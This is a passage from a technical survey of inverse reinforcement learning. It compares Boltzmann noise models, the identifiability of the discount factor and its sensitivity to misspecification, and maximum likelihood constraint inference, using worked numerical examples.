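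Label bias can make a worse path the most probable one. Suppose A leads to one path worth 9.5, and B leads to eight, one worth 10 and seven worth 9.9. A walker who follows the optimal-Q model with β = 1 takes A's path 38% of the time and the best path only 8%. Under the trajectory model, the best path is always the most probable.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and tested predictions on 7,403 trips. The trajectory model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 77% for the optimal-Q model and 72% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. The trajectory model also gave the observed routes higher probabilities than the optimal-Q model did. If the reported logarithms are natural, a typical route was about 2.9 times as probable under the trajectory model.

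This is evidence for the trajectory model, but its advantage in matching routes is small. Ziebart and colleagues also fitted their model on a restricted set of reasonably good paths, which sped up computation and limited routes that go in circles. Leaving out alternatives makes every remaining path more probable, so the restriction may explain part of the difference in probabilities.

Counting paths also reintroduces the problem of near-duplicates, which the grid experiment by Bobu and colleagues illustrated. The optimal-Q model avoids this problem when all the near-duplicates follow from a single option, because that option's value is the value of the best path among them. But neither model is right in general, since the trajectory model's predictions depend on how many paths the observer's map contains, and the optimal-Q model's depend on where those paths branch.

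### What the walker expects at the second junction

A soft-Q agent allows for its own future mistakes only in a limited sense. Rawat and Rust split the soft Q-value into the expected reward, given how the agent will actually choose later, and the expected value of the shocks that the agent will see and the observer will not. For option B the first part is 9 and the second is log 8 ≈ 2.08. On this reading, future noise makes B more attractive to the walker, because one of the eight paths will probably be unusually pleasant on the day.

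A walker who regarded the noise as error would count only the first part. To see the difference, suppose that the second junction has one path worth 11 and seven worth 9. With β = 1, a noisy walker who gets there takes the best path 51% of the time. The models value the junction as follows:

| What the walker expects at the second junction | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A flawless choice (optimal-Q) | 11 | 27% |
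| A choice that responds to new shocks (soft-Q) | 11.67 | 16% |
| A noisy choice, with the noise counted as error | 10.03 | 49% |

The last row perhaps most literally describes an agent that knows it makes mistakes, and none of the three standard models matches it. Such a walker avoids places with many ways to go wrong, which a soft-Q walker never does because an extra option always raises the soft value of a state.

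### A sure thing or a gamble

Random outcomes cause a more serious problem for the trajectory model. Suppose an agent with β = 1 can take a sure reward of 6 or toss a fair coin for 10 or 0. The agent no longer decides the whole trajectory, because the coin decides part of it. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its random events:

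P(τ) ∝ exp(βR(τ)) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The sure reward has a weight of exp(6) ≈ 403. Winning the toss has a weight of 0.5 × exp(10) ≈ 11,013, and losing has a weight of 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.5. The gamble therefore gets 96% of the probability, although its average payoff is only 5. The formula also makes a win 22,026 times as probable as a loss, as though the agent could choose how a fair coin lands.

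The soft-Q model takes the average before it applies the exponential. The gamble has a Q-value of 5, the sure reward has a Q-value of 6, and the agent gambles 27% of the time. The optimal-Q model gives the same probability because the agent has no further choices after the toss.

In the trajectory model, the gamble is as attractive as a sure reward of log(0.5 × exp(10) + 0.5) ≈ 9.31. Raising β increases this equivalent reward, which is 9.93 at β = 10 and approaches 10 as β goes to infinity. In that limit the agent always gambles, whereas a perfect optimiser always takes the sure reward of 6. So when outcomes are random, a high β in this model no longer means that behaviour is close to optimal.

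The backward sampling procedure gives yet another result. Like the formula, it has the agent gamble 96% of the time, but it then uses the real probabilities for the toss. About 48% of the sampled runs therefore end in a win and 48% in a loss, while the formula puts almost all of the 96% on winning. The two differ here, although they produce the same trajectories in a deterministic task.

Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. Their exact version fixes the result of every possible action in advance, applies the deterministic model to each possible set of results, and averages the resulting probabilities. An agent would gamble 98% of the time if it knew the coin toss would win, and 0.2% of the time if it knew the toss would lose. The average, 49%, is therefore the gambling rate of an agent that knows the result before choosing.

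To reach the simpler formula, they assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every random outcome. But in the coin example, Z is about 55 times larger if the coin is going to win than if it is going to lose. The assumption didn't affect the taxi study because they modelled the road network as deterministic. Scobee and Sastry make the same assumption when they extend their constraint method to random outcomes, and acknowledge that a full treatment would need maximum causal entropy.

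### Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

The entropy of a trajectory has two sources, the agent's choices and the environment's random events. Gleave and Toyer show that the total is the sum of the two. The part that comes from the agent is the causal entropy:

H = Σₜ γᵗ × (entropy of the action at time t, given the state at time t)

The original maximum entropy principle counts both parts, which creates a bias towards actions with uncertain results. To isolate this bias, we can keep the coin fair and find the policy with the highest sum of expected reward and total entropy. The coin's entropy then raises the value of gambling by log 2 ≈ 0.69, from 5 to 5.69, and the agent gambles 42% of the time. If we replace total entropy with causal entropy, this bonus disappears and the agent gambles 27% of the time. The trajectory formula gives a much higher figure, 96%, because it also changes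 the odds of the coin.

The word "causal" refers to what the agent can know when it acts. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that future states cannot influence earlier actions, because the agent doesn't learn how a random event turns out until it has acted. Standard conditional models condition each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones, whereas causal entropy conditions it only on the states and actions up to that moment. In a deterministic task the environment contributes no entropy, so the two principles give the same result.

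The 2010 paper also proves that the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss for an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the average features of the behaviour, and who must predict each action from what has happened so far. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to the agent's actions. The 2008 approach lacks this guarantee when outcomes are random.

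The same paper includes an experiment with a simulated helicopter, which learned to hover from five imperfect demonstrations. The controller based on causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, while a controller from an earlier method that looks for a single clearly best behaviour did poorly. The paper did not compare the causal model with the trajectory or optimal-Q model, so the result supports modelling noise but is little evidence about which noise model is best.

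### Which model recent work assumes

Recent papers differ on which model is standard. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the optimal-Q rule the "standard Boltzmann rationality model". Their method estimates a probability distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it. It assumes the demonstrator judges every action by what an optimal agent could achieve afterwards.

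Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use two of the rules to learn a single reward function from several kinds of human feedback. For demonstrations, they assume the optimal-Q model. When a person compares two recorded trajectories, they assume that the person prefers each one with probability proportional to exp(β times its return). This is the trajectory rule with two options, and it requires no foresight because the person has already seen how both trajectories end. With β = 1, someone who compares a recording of a won coin toss with a recording of the sure 6 prefers the win 98% of the time. That is a reasonable judgement about the outcome, but it doesn't show that gambling was a good decision.

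Work closer to economics tends to use soft Q-values. Rawat and Rust describe two examples from 2025. GLADIUS, a method by Kang and colleagues, trains one neural network to estimate soft Q-values and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, and gets the reward by subtraction. Adusumilli and Eckardt estimate rewards from recorded transitions without modeling the transition probabilities. In the economic interpretation, the agent in these models expects new shocks at every later step and plans to take advantage of them.

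Not all users of the soft-Q model accept this interpretation. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, which replaced the trajectory model with the soft-Q model to infer constraints when actions can misfire, calls the resemblance to the Bellman equation coincidental. On that view, the soft values are normalising constants that make the probabilities add up to 1, and they express the observer's ignorance rather than the agent's plans. Both interpretations give the same predictions. An observer who uses soft Q-values still expects the walker to choose B 75% of the time, and will be wrong if the walker only looks at the best path behind each option.

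The choice between the optimal-Q and soft-Q models has to depend on what the demonstrator can foresee, because both models allow the same computational shortcut. Bajgar and colleagues work with Q-values because computing rewards from them takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards means solving the whole task. GLADIUS takes the same shortcut with soft Q-values. An observer who already knows β from simpler decisions can test what the demonstrator foresees by looking at first choices at junctions like the one between A and B.

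## What the discount factor does and whether it can be recovered

Every model in the previous section contains the discount factor γ, and the examples mostly set it to 0.9 or 1. An observer of a real agent has to estimate or assume γ, which affects how noisy the agent's choices look and usually can't be determined from those choices alone.

### Impatience, interruption and foresight

The most common interpretation of γ is impatience. A traveller with γ = 0.9 values a reward ten steps away at about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the same reward now.

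γ can also describe a patient traveller whose trip may end at any time. Suppose that after each step there is a 10% chance that a storm ends the trip for good. The traveller is still on the road after t steps with probability 0.9ᵗ, so a reward at step t adds 0.9ᵗ times its size to the expected total. The expected total is the discounted return with γ = 0.9, and the traveller makes the same choices as an impatient one.

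The average length of such a trip, if nothing else ends it, is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. People often use this number as a rough measure of how far ahead an agent looks, but later rewards still count. In an endless stream of equal rewards with γ = 0.9, 35% of the total value comes after the first 10 steps.

Impatience and the risk of interruption lead to the same choices, but only interruption stops trips from reaching the goal. If the storms are real, 19% of trips on the short route and 34% on the long one end early, whereas a traveller who is merely impatient always arrives. Counting interrupted trips gives only an upper limit on γ, because a traveller can be both impatient and at risk. The γ that governs choices is then the discount due to impatience multiplied by the chance of avoiding interruption at each step.

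A third interpretation is limited foresight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care doctors who differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators. The paper models the more aggressive doctors as having a smaller γ, because they prioritize immediate changes in the patient's condition. A smaller γ only approximates limited foresight, since someone who plans exactly three steps ahead ignores the fourth step completely, while discounting just reduces its weight.

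Some modelers also have a computational reason to keep γ low. Rawat and Rust note that the simplest way to solve the Bellman equation, which is to update all the values repeatedly, is very slow when γ is close to 1. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so reducing that error to a thousandth of its initial size takes 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

### A patient traveller looks careless

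At the fork F, the short route is worth 10γ² and the long route 10γ⁴. The difference is 10γ²(1−γ²). With β = 1, this gives:

| γ | Short route | Long route | Difference | Share of short trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 0.71 | 5.04 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 6.56 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 9.80 | 9.61 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

Raising γ increases the value of reaching the goal, as judged from the traveller's current position, but reduces the share of that value lost to a two-step delay. The difference in value between arriving on time and arriving two steps late is largest when γ² = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.71. A very impatient traveller (low γ) chooses almost at random because the goal is too far away to be worth much, and a very patient one (high γ) does so because the delay removes little of the goal's value.

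An observer who assumes the wrong γ will therefore misjudge β. Suppose the traveller has γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and takes the short route 55% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will estimate β at about 0.13 and conclude that the traveller is careless. If the true γ is instead 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.99, the estimate of β is about 7.9.

Distance has a similar effect even if γ and β stay fixed. If the goal is 20 steps away by one branch and 22 by the other, the branches differ in value by only 0.23 at γ = 0.9, and the traveller takes the shorter one 56% of the time.

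With γ = 1, the traveller has no reason to hurry unless the modeler adds one, such as a penalty for each step. A penalty of 0.77 per step gives a difference of 1.54 at F, and the traveller makes the short trip 82% of the time, the same as with γ = 0.9. The observer cannot tell from the choices at this fork whether the traveller discounts the future or dislikes walking.

### Noise that grows along the trajectory

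The previous section showed that the trajectory model and the soft-Q model coincide in deterministic tasks when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the trajectory model with discounted returns makes the agent noisier as time passes. The model gives each trajectory the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …])

Suppose the agent has reached state sₜ at step t. All the trajectories that share its history have the same first t terms, so these cancel when we compare the ways of continuing. Taking the factor γᵗ out of the remaining terms leaves each continuation with a weight of

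exp(βγᵗ[R(sₜ,aₜ) + γR(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) + …])

The expression in brackets is the discounted return as the agent would calculate it at step t. The agent therefore behaves as if its rationality parameter were βγᵗ. At γ = 0.9, this effective parameter falls to 35% of its initial value after 10 steps and to 12% after 20.

In the soft-Q model, β stays constant. The reason is visible in the objective that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use for this agent, which maximises the expected value of

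Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ,aₜ) + (1/β) × (entropy of the choice at step t)]

Here γᵗ shrinks the reward and the entropy bonus equally, so their relative weight stays the same. The trajectory model corresponds to the same objective, but with γᵗ applied only to the reward. Later rewards then shrink while the bonus for spreading out choices keeps its full size, so choices become more random over time.

Suppose a traveller with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 reaches the fork F after ten steps. The traveller still takes the short route 82% of the time under the soft-Q model, but 63% of the time under the trajectory model. If half of the visits to F are at the start of a trip and half are after ten steps, an observer who fits a single β to data from the trajectory model will get about 0.64, which fits neither group.

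The two models also differ in when they predict detours. Suppose a trip takes 20 steps and has a single fork, where the longer branch adds two steps. If the fork is at the start, both models predict that the traveller takes the longer branch 44% of the time. If the fork is two steps before the goal, the soft-Q model predicts 18%, because the same delay lowers the discounted value by more when the reward is close. The trajectory model still predicts 44%, because the effective β falls by exactly enough to offset the larger difference in value.

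The trajectory model's prediction might suit someone who fixes the whole route before leaving, when a careless choice about the last stretch seems to matter little, but it is odd for someone who decides again at every fork. The prediction also depends on when the observer starts recording. If the observer starts ten steps late and calls that moment step 0, the model assigns the traveller a different amount of noise at the same fork. The optimal-Q and soft-Q models avoid this problem.

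### Why choices alone don't reveal γ

Suppose an observer has watched a soft-Q agent for so long that the policy π and the transition probabilities are known exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that this record is compatible with every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Choose any such γ, any positive β and any number v(s) for each state, and define the reward as

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

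To check that this works, suppose that v is the agent's soft value function. In the Q-value, the sums over s′ cancel, which leaves

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s)

So exp(βQ(s,a)) equals π(a|s) × exp(βv(s)). Because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, summing exp(βQ(s,a)) over actions gives exp(βv(s)). The soft value of s is therefore v(s), as we supposed, and the Boltzmann rule gives exactly the observed π(a|s).

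The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere. With β = 1, the traveller then gets a reward of −0.19 for setting out on the short route, −1.73 for setting out on the long one, and zero for every other move, including arrival at the goal. The traveller takes the short route 82% of the time whether γ is 0, 0.5 or 0.99, because there are no rewards after the first step to discount.

Until something changes, the traveller who only cares about the first step is hard to distinguish from one who wants to reach the goal. If roadworks lengthen the short route to four steps, a traveller with γ = 0.9 who wants to reach the goal becomes indifferent and divides trips equally between the routes. The traveller who only cares about the first step still takes the lengthened route 82% of the time.

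Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a policy contains 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The reward function contains 40 numbers, and γ and β are also unknown. Even if the observer knows γ and β, one number per state, v(s), remains free.

Economists knew this result long before. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) trace it to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in every state, for example at zero. This determines v but not γ. For each γ, exactly one reward function fits the choices, so choice data cannot distinguish between values of γ.

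Researchers usually choose a value for γ. Abbring and Daljord mention 0.95 as typical and complain that such choices often lack economic justification, since estimates of discounting vary a lot between populations and types of decision. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) still treats γ as known. It also sets β to 1, which fixes the reward scale.

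### Restrictions that narrow down γ

To estimate γ, the observer needs a situation in which the future changes but the immediate reward doesn't. Abbring and Daljord call this an exclusion restriction. In one of their examples, a study of textbook buyers, the expected resale price affects what a student gets later but not the benefit of the book now.

The idea works especially well when one action ends the process. Suppose a prospector can dig for another day or go home for good, and going home is worth 0. The soft-Q model then gives going home a probability of exp(−βV(s)), so the observer can read βV(s) off the choices as −log π(home|s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

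log-odds of digging in s = βR(s,dig) − γ × (expected value of log π(home|s′))

Now suppose that a day's digging costs the same at two sites. After a day at Site 1, the prospector goes home with probability 20%, and after a day at Site 2, with probability 50%. The expected logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.916. If the prospector digs 70% of the time at Site 1 and 50% at Site 2, the log-odds differ by 0.847, and γ is 0.847/0.916, or about 0.92. The cost of digging cancels, and the observer doesn't need to know β.

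In general, an exclusion restriction gives an equation for γ that can have several solutions, but only finitely many if we exclude values near 1. Abbring and Daljord prove that the solution is unique in stopping problems like this one and in renewal problems, where an action such as replacing a worn engine resets the state.

In the fork F, the same behaviour can match two discount factors. Even if the observer knows that arrival is worth 10 and β is 1, a share of 82% short trips fits both γ = 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.44. At γ = 0.9 the traveller is fairly patient, so the discounted value of arrival is high and the longer trip's extra delay removes little of it, whereas at γ ≈ 0.44 the discounted value is low but the extra delay removes most of it.

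Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. If the prospector's choices implied γ = 1.3, the observer would know that some assumption was wrong. The noise model could be wrong. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if the observer assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the unobserved shocks, every γ between 0 and 1 fits again. The assumed form of discounting could also be wrong. An agent with an extra preference for the present has two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying them takes at least two exclusion restrictions.

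Watching the same agent in a second environment helps identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment, determines the reward up to a constant. Each set of observations leaves its own function v undetermined, but usually only the true reward, shifted by a constant, fits both sets. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition on these two functions. If nonconstant choices of both can produce the same change in the reward, a false reward also fits both sets. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar condition from the theory of reward shaping.

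These results assume that the observer knows the discount factors. Yao and colleagues drop this assumption and consider several experts who share one reward function, which depends only on the state, but have different unknown values of γ. If the observer guesses these values wrongly, there may be no reward function that reproduces all the policies, in which case the observer can discard the guess. But a wrong guess may also be consistent with exactly one reward function, up to a constant, and that function may not be the one the experts share.

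Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks with three experts each. They tried combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed a reward function that fit all three experts. They report a test with two experts for only one of the tasks. Every combination fit in that test, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions did badly on new tasks.

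Rawat and Rust summarise this work as showing that both the rewards and the discount factors can be recovered from the behaviour of experts with different horizons. This claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from numerical searches in three small tasks where the researchers knew the experts' policies exactly. With policies estimated from limited data, a wrong combination of rewards and discount factors could fit about as well as the true one.

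### How far a small error in γ can mislead

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong an inferred reward function can be when the observer's model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between the true and inferred reward functions by comparing how the two rank all possible policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated.

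An observer who uses the wrong discount factor γ provably cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, even with unlimited data and no matter how small the error in γ is. This holds for perfect optimality, the optimal-Q model and the soft-Q model, in any environment where actions affect the next state.

The proof uses rewards and penalties that cancel at one discount factor but not at another, a technique called potential shaping. Suppose the traveller's true reward function includes a penalty of 900 for entering A and a reward of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 900 at the fork, so the two cancel and the short route remains better. At γ = 0.89, the later reward is worth 890, so together they lower the short route's value by 10, from 7.92 to −2.08. The long route is worth 6.27, and a traveller with β = 1 takes the short route about once in 4,200 trips.

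An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 believes the charge and the payment cancel out. To explain why the traveller avoids the short route, this observer has to infer that the traveller dislikes it for some other reason. At γ = 0.9, the true reward function favours the short route, but the inferred one favours the long route.

Reward terms of 900 and 1,000 are strange in a task where arrival is worth 10. Without them, reducing γ from 0.9 to 0.89 only raises the share of short trips from 82% to 84%. The theorem concerns the worst case over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions could avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inferred rewards improved as the behavioural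 model became more accurate. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that small errors in γ usually do much harm.

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities. In their example, the ground of a grid may be icy, in which case an agent that tries to move right slides right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, while another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1 on ice. If leftward moves get the negative of the corresponding rightward rewards, the two functions are indistinguishable on ice, but on dry ground the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

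A further theorem shows that, under any model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, two reward functions with opposite rankings can produce almost the same behaviour. A small error in the observed policy can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. For example, if arrival is worth 0.01 to one traveller and −0.01 to another, both choose almost at random at F. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because adding rewards that cancel out can make a reward function large without making any choice matter more.

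Errors in β are harmless by the same standard. If the observer assumes β = 3 for a traveller whose true β is 1, it will infer that arrival is worth 3.33 instead of 10, since only the product of β and the reward matters. All policies keep their order. Skalse and Abate report that this holds for an error of any size in β, in both the optimal-Q and soft-Q models. The wrong β distorts the scale of the rewards, which their measure ignores.

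### Why a γ that is too low can help

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) reports a seemingly contrary result. When an observer learns a reward function from limited data, using a γ below the expert's often leads to behaviour closer to the expert's.

They measure success differently. They compute the best policy for the inferred reward function and the observer's γ, then use the true reward and the true γ to calculate how much value this policy loses compared with the expert's. They also assume that the expert is perfectly optimal, with no noise in its choices.

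Write H for the observer's horizon 1/(1−γ) and H₀ for the expert's. If H is no longer than H₀, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

loss ≤ R_max × [2H² √(L/2N) + H₀ − H]

R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of state-action pairs in the data, and L is a logarithmic term that grows with the number of policies the observer's model can produce. A longer horizon reduces H₀ − H but increases the H² term, which reflects the risk of overfitting the data. The sum can be smallest at a horizon shorter than the expert's.

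The bound is too loose to show how large the benefit is. With a true γ of 0.99, H₀ is 100 and no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. If the observer uses γ = 0.9, the term H₀ − H alone is 90. Part of the proof also assumes that a low γ allows few policies, and just one when γ = 0. This holds only if all the candidate reward functions agree on the best immediate action in each state. Otherwise, as the choice v = 0 showed, a reward function can reproduce any policy at γ = 0.

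The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of simulated grid, with ten random examples of each and a true γ of 0.99. In two kinds the reward came from a few goal squares, and in the other two it depended on nearby objects. They tested two algorithms with different amounts of data and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best γ (or, for one algorithm, the best planning horizon) was below the true value in every task and for every amount of data.

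The best discount factor was high when data were scarcest, dropped sharply as data increased, and then slowly rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that with very few examples, looking further ahead helps extend the expert's behavior to nearby states that the data don't cover. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting becomes the bigger problem.

An observer can choose γ without knowing the expert's policy in every state by holding back some of the data. Xu and colleagues learned from 80% of the data, tried 20 values of γ and kept the one that best predicted the remaining 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than using the true γ of 0.99. All 20 values were below 0.99, so the test could not have selected a γ above the true value.

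Both results can be true because a reward function can work well with the γ used to infer it and badly with any other. Suppose an observer assumes γ = 0 and infers the rewards of −0.19 and −1.73 for the first steps of the two routes, plus −100 for the only move available at A. At γ = 0, the −100 has no effect on the choice at F, and the rewards reproduce the traveller's behaviour exactly. Anyone who uses the same rewards with γ = 0.9 will predict that the traveller avoids A. Xu and colleagues would count the inferred rewards and γ as a success because they judge the policy the two produce together, but Skalse and Abate would count the reward function as a failure because they judge how it ranks policies at a given γ.

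Someone who only wants to copy an expert in a familiar environment can therefore treat γ as a setting to tune. An observer has less freedom to do this when trying to learn what the expert values, because a lower γ may improve the copy by distorting the explanation of the expert's behavior.

### When the observer knows the reward

Constraint inference fixes the rewards in advance, so an error in β is no longer harmless. An observer who assumes β = 3 for a traveller whose true β is 1 expects long trips 1% of the time but sees them 18% of the time, and has to explain the difference without changing the rewards.

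On the other hand, a known reward function leaves no room for hidden payments that cancel, so γ becomes much easier to estimate. Suppose the traveller also passes a second fork, where one branch reaches the goal in one step and the other in two. The difference in value there is 10γ(1−γ). Dividing the log-odds at F by the log-odds at this fork gives

γ²(1−γ²) / [γ(1−γ)] = γ(1+γ)

Dividing the log-odds of taking the shorter branch at F by the log-odds at the second fork cancels both β and the value of the goal, leaving γ(1+γ). This increases with γ, so only one value of γ fits the ratio. If the traveller takes the shorter branch 82.3% of the time at F and 71.1% at the second fork, the ratio is 1.71, γ is 0.9 and β is 1.

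Small samples make these estimates unreliable. If the observed share at the second fork is 75% instead of 71%, the estimate of γ falls to 0.78 and that of β to 0.65. An error of four percentage points is common with 100 trips through that fork. The calculation also requires every branch to be open, because a hidden barrier would distort the estimate of γ. A wrong γ can also make an open route look closed.

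## Inferring a constraint from what demonstrators never do

An observer who knows the reward function, β and γ can calculate how often a demonstrator would take each route if every route were open. If demonstrators never take a route that should be popular, the route may be closed. Scobee and Sastry used this idea to rank possible constraints by how well they explain a set of demonstrations. Their method needs a nominal MDP with a known reward function, and demonstrations that never violate the constraint the observer is looking for.

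### How an absence becomes evidence

Scobee and Sastry use the trajectory model, so a trajectory τ in the nominal MDP has probability exp(βR(τ))/Z. Adding a constraint C gives every trajectory that violates it probability 0. The other trajectories keep their weights, but we now divide by a smaller total, Z(C), which is the sum of only those weights.

Write p for the probability that an unconstrained agent would have used one of the deleted trajectories. The surviving trajectories hold the remaining share of the weight, so Z(C) = (1−p)Z, and each of them becomes 1/(1−p) times more probable. If there are N independent demonstrations and none of them violates C, the likelihood ratio is

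P(data | C) / P(data | no constraint) = (1−p)^(−N)

The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories cancel, so it makes no difference to this comparison whether the demonstrators took good or bad surviving routes.

At the fork F, a traveller with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 takes the short route with probability 0.823 when both routes are open. One long trip therefore favours "the short route is closed" over "both routes are open" by 1/0.177, or 5.7 to 1. Three long trips favour it by about 181 to 1. A single short trip would reduce the ratio to 0, because nobody can use a closed route.

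The quantity (1−p)^N is the probability that N unconstrained demonstrators would all avoid the deleted trajectories by chance. If both routes were open, three travellers would all take the long one about once in 181 times.

How much this should convince the observer depends on how common closures are. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally probable before seeing the data, so the constraint that makes the data most likely is also the most probable given the data. Suppose instead that fallen trees close the short route on one day in a hundred. After one long trip, the probability that the route is closed today is only 5%. It rises to 65% after three long trips and 98% after five.

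Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, apply Bayes' rule in this way to a single candidate constraint:

P(C | data) = P(C) / [P(C) + (1−p)^N × (1−P(C))]

The minus sign in the denominator of their printed formula must be a misprint, because it would give probabilities above 1 or below 0.

### Why the likelihood always favours more constraints

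The ratio (1−p)^(−N) is at least 1, so a constraint that no demonstration violates never makes the data less likely. It makes them more likely whenever an unconstrained agent had some chance of violating it. If the observer can forbid any set of state-action pairs, the maximum likelihood solution forbids every pair that doesn't appear in the data.

This inference can go badly wrong. If we add the three-step middle route to the fork and leave all three routes open, the traveller takes the long route on 13% of trips, so there is a 50% chance that five trips include no long one. When that happens, forbidding the long route doubles the likelihood of the data, even though the route is open.

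The problem gets worse as the observer considers more candidates. Suppose a map has 100 open squares, each with a 10% chance of going unvisited in the data. About ten will go unvisited, and the likelihood ratio for forbidding each will be 10 to 1. Candidate size matters too. Stocking and colleagues recommend comparing regions of equal size, because a larger region deletes more trajectories and can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's imperfect choices.

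Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to prevent this overfitting. The observer could list plausible constraints in advance, which requires knowing the system well. The observer could also penalise large sets of constraints, but would then have to compare every combination, of which 100 candidates have about 10³⁰. They choose the third option, adding small constraints one at a time and stopping early.

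### Adding one constraint at a time

Each candidate forbids one state, one action regardless of state, or one feature, such as stepping on green ground. In each round, the observer discards the candidates that any demonstration violates, calculates p for the rest and adds the one with the largest p. The next round repeats the calculation with that constraint in place.

To find p for a square on a grid, the observer needs the share of trajectories that visit the square at least once. The standard algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues gives the expected number of visits instead, so a trajectory that crosses the square three times counts three times. Scobee and Sastry's modified version moves forward through time and tracks, for each state, how much of the probability there belongs to trajectories that have already met each candidate feature. It then adds only first encounters, which gives p for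 every candidate in one pass.

Choosing a fixed number of constraints that together delete as much probability as possible is an example of the maximum coverage problem, which is computationally hard to solve exactly. Picking the best single constraint in each round is a greedy shortcut with a known guarantee. After i rounds, the chosen constraints delete at least

1 − ((i−1)/i)^i

of the probability that the best possible set of i constraints would delete. This is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

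The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the probability deleted, while the likelihood depends on the probability that survives. Suppose barriers X and Y each delete 45% of the probability, with no overlap, and barrier Z deletes 50%, half of it shared with X and half with Y. The greedy method picks Z first and then X or Y, which deletes another 20%. The total is 70%, or 78% of the 90% that the best pair, X and Y, would delete. But 30% of the probability survives instead of 10%, so each demonstration is a third as probable as under X and Y, and ten demonstrations together are about 59,000 times less probable.

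A third round would add the missing barrier and bring the total to 90%. But the greedy method never removes a constraint, so Z would stay on the list even though X and Y would explain everything without it.

### When to stop

Scobee and Sastry base their stopping rule on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the data:

D = Σ P_data(τ) × log[P_data(τ) / P_model(τ)]

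P_data(τ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory τ, and P_model(τ) is its probability under the model. D is 0 if the two match exactly and grows as the model gives lower probability to what the demonstrators did. The method stops when the best remaining candidate would reduce D by no more than a chosen threshold.

A constraint makes every demonstration 1/(1−p) times more probable, so it reduces D by −log(1−p). A threshold on this reduction therefore sets a minimum value of p. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 for their main results, which requires a constraint to remove more than 9.5% of the probability.

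The number of demonstrations does not appear in this rule. Scobee and Sastry wanted it that way, because a larger data set has a lower probability even if each demonstration is equally probable. But the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of demonstrations, as the figures for a candidate exactly at the threshold show:

| Demonstrations | Likelihood ratio if none violates the candidate | Chance of this if the candidate is open |
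|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 37% |
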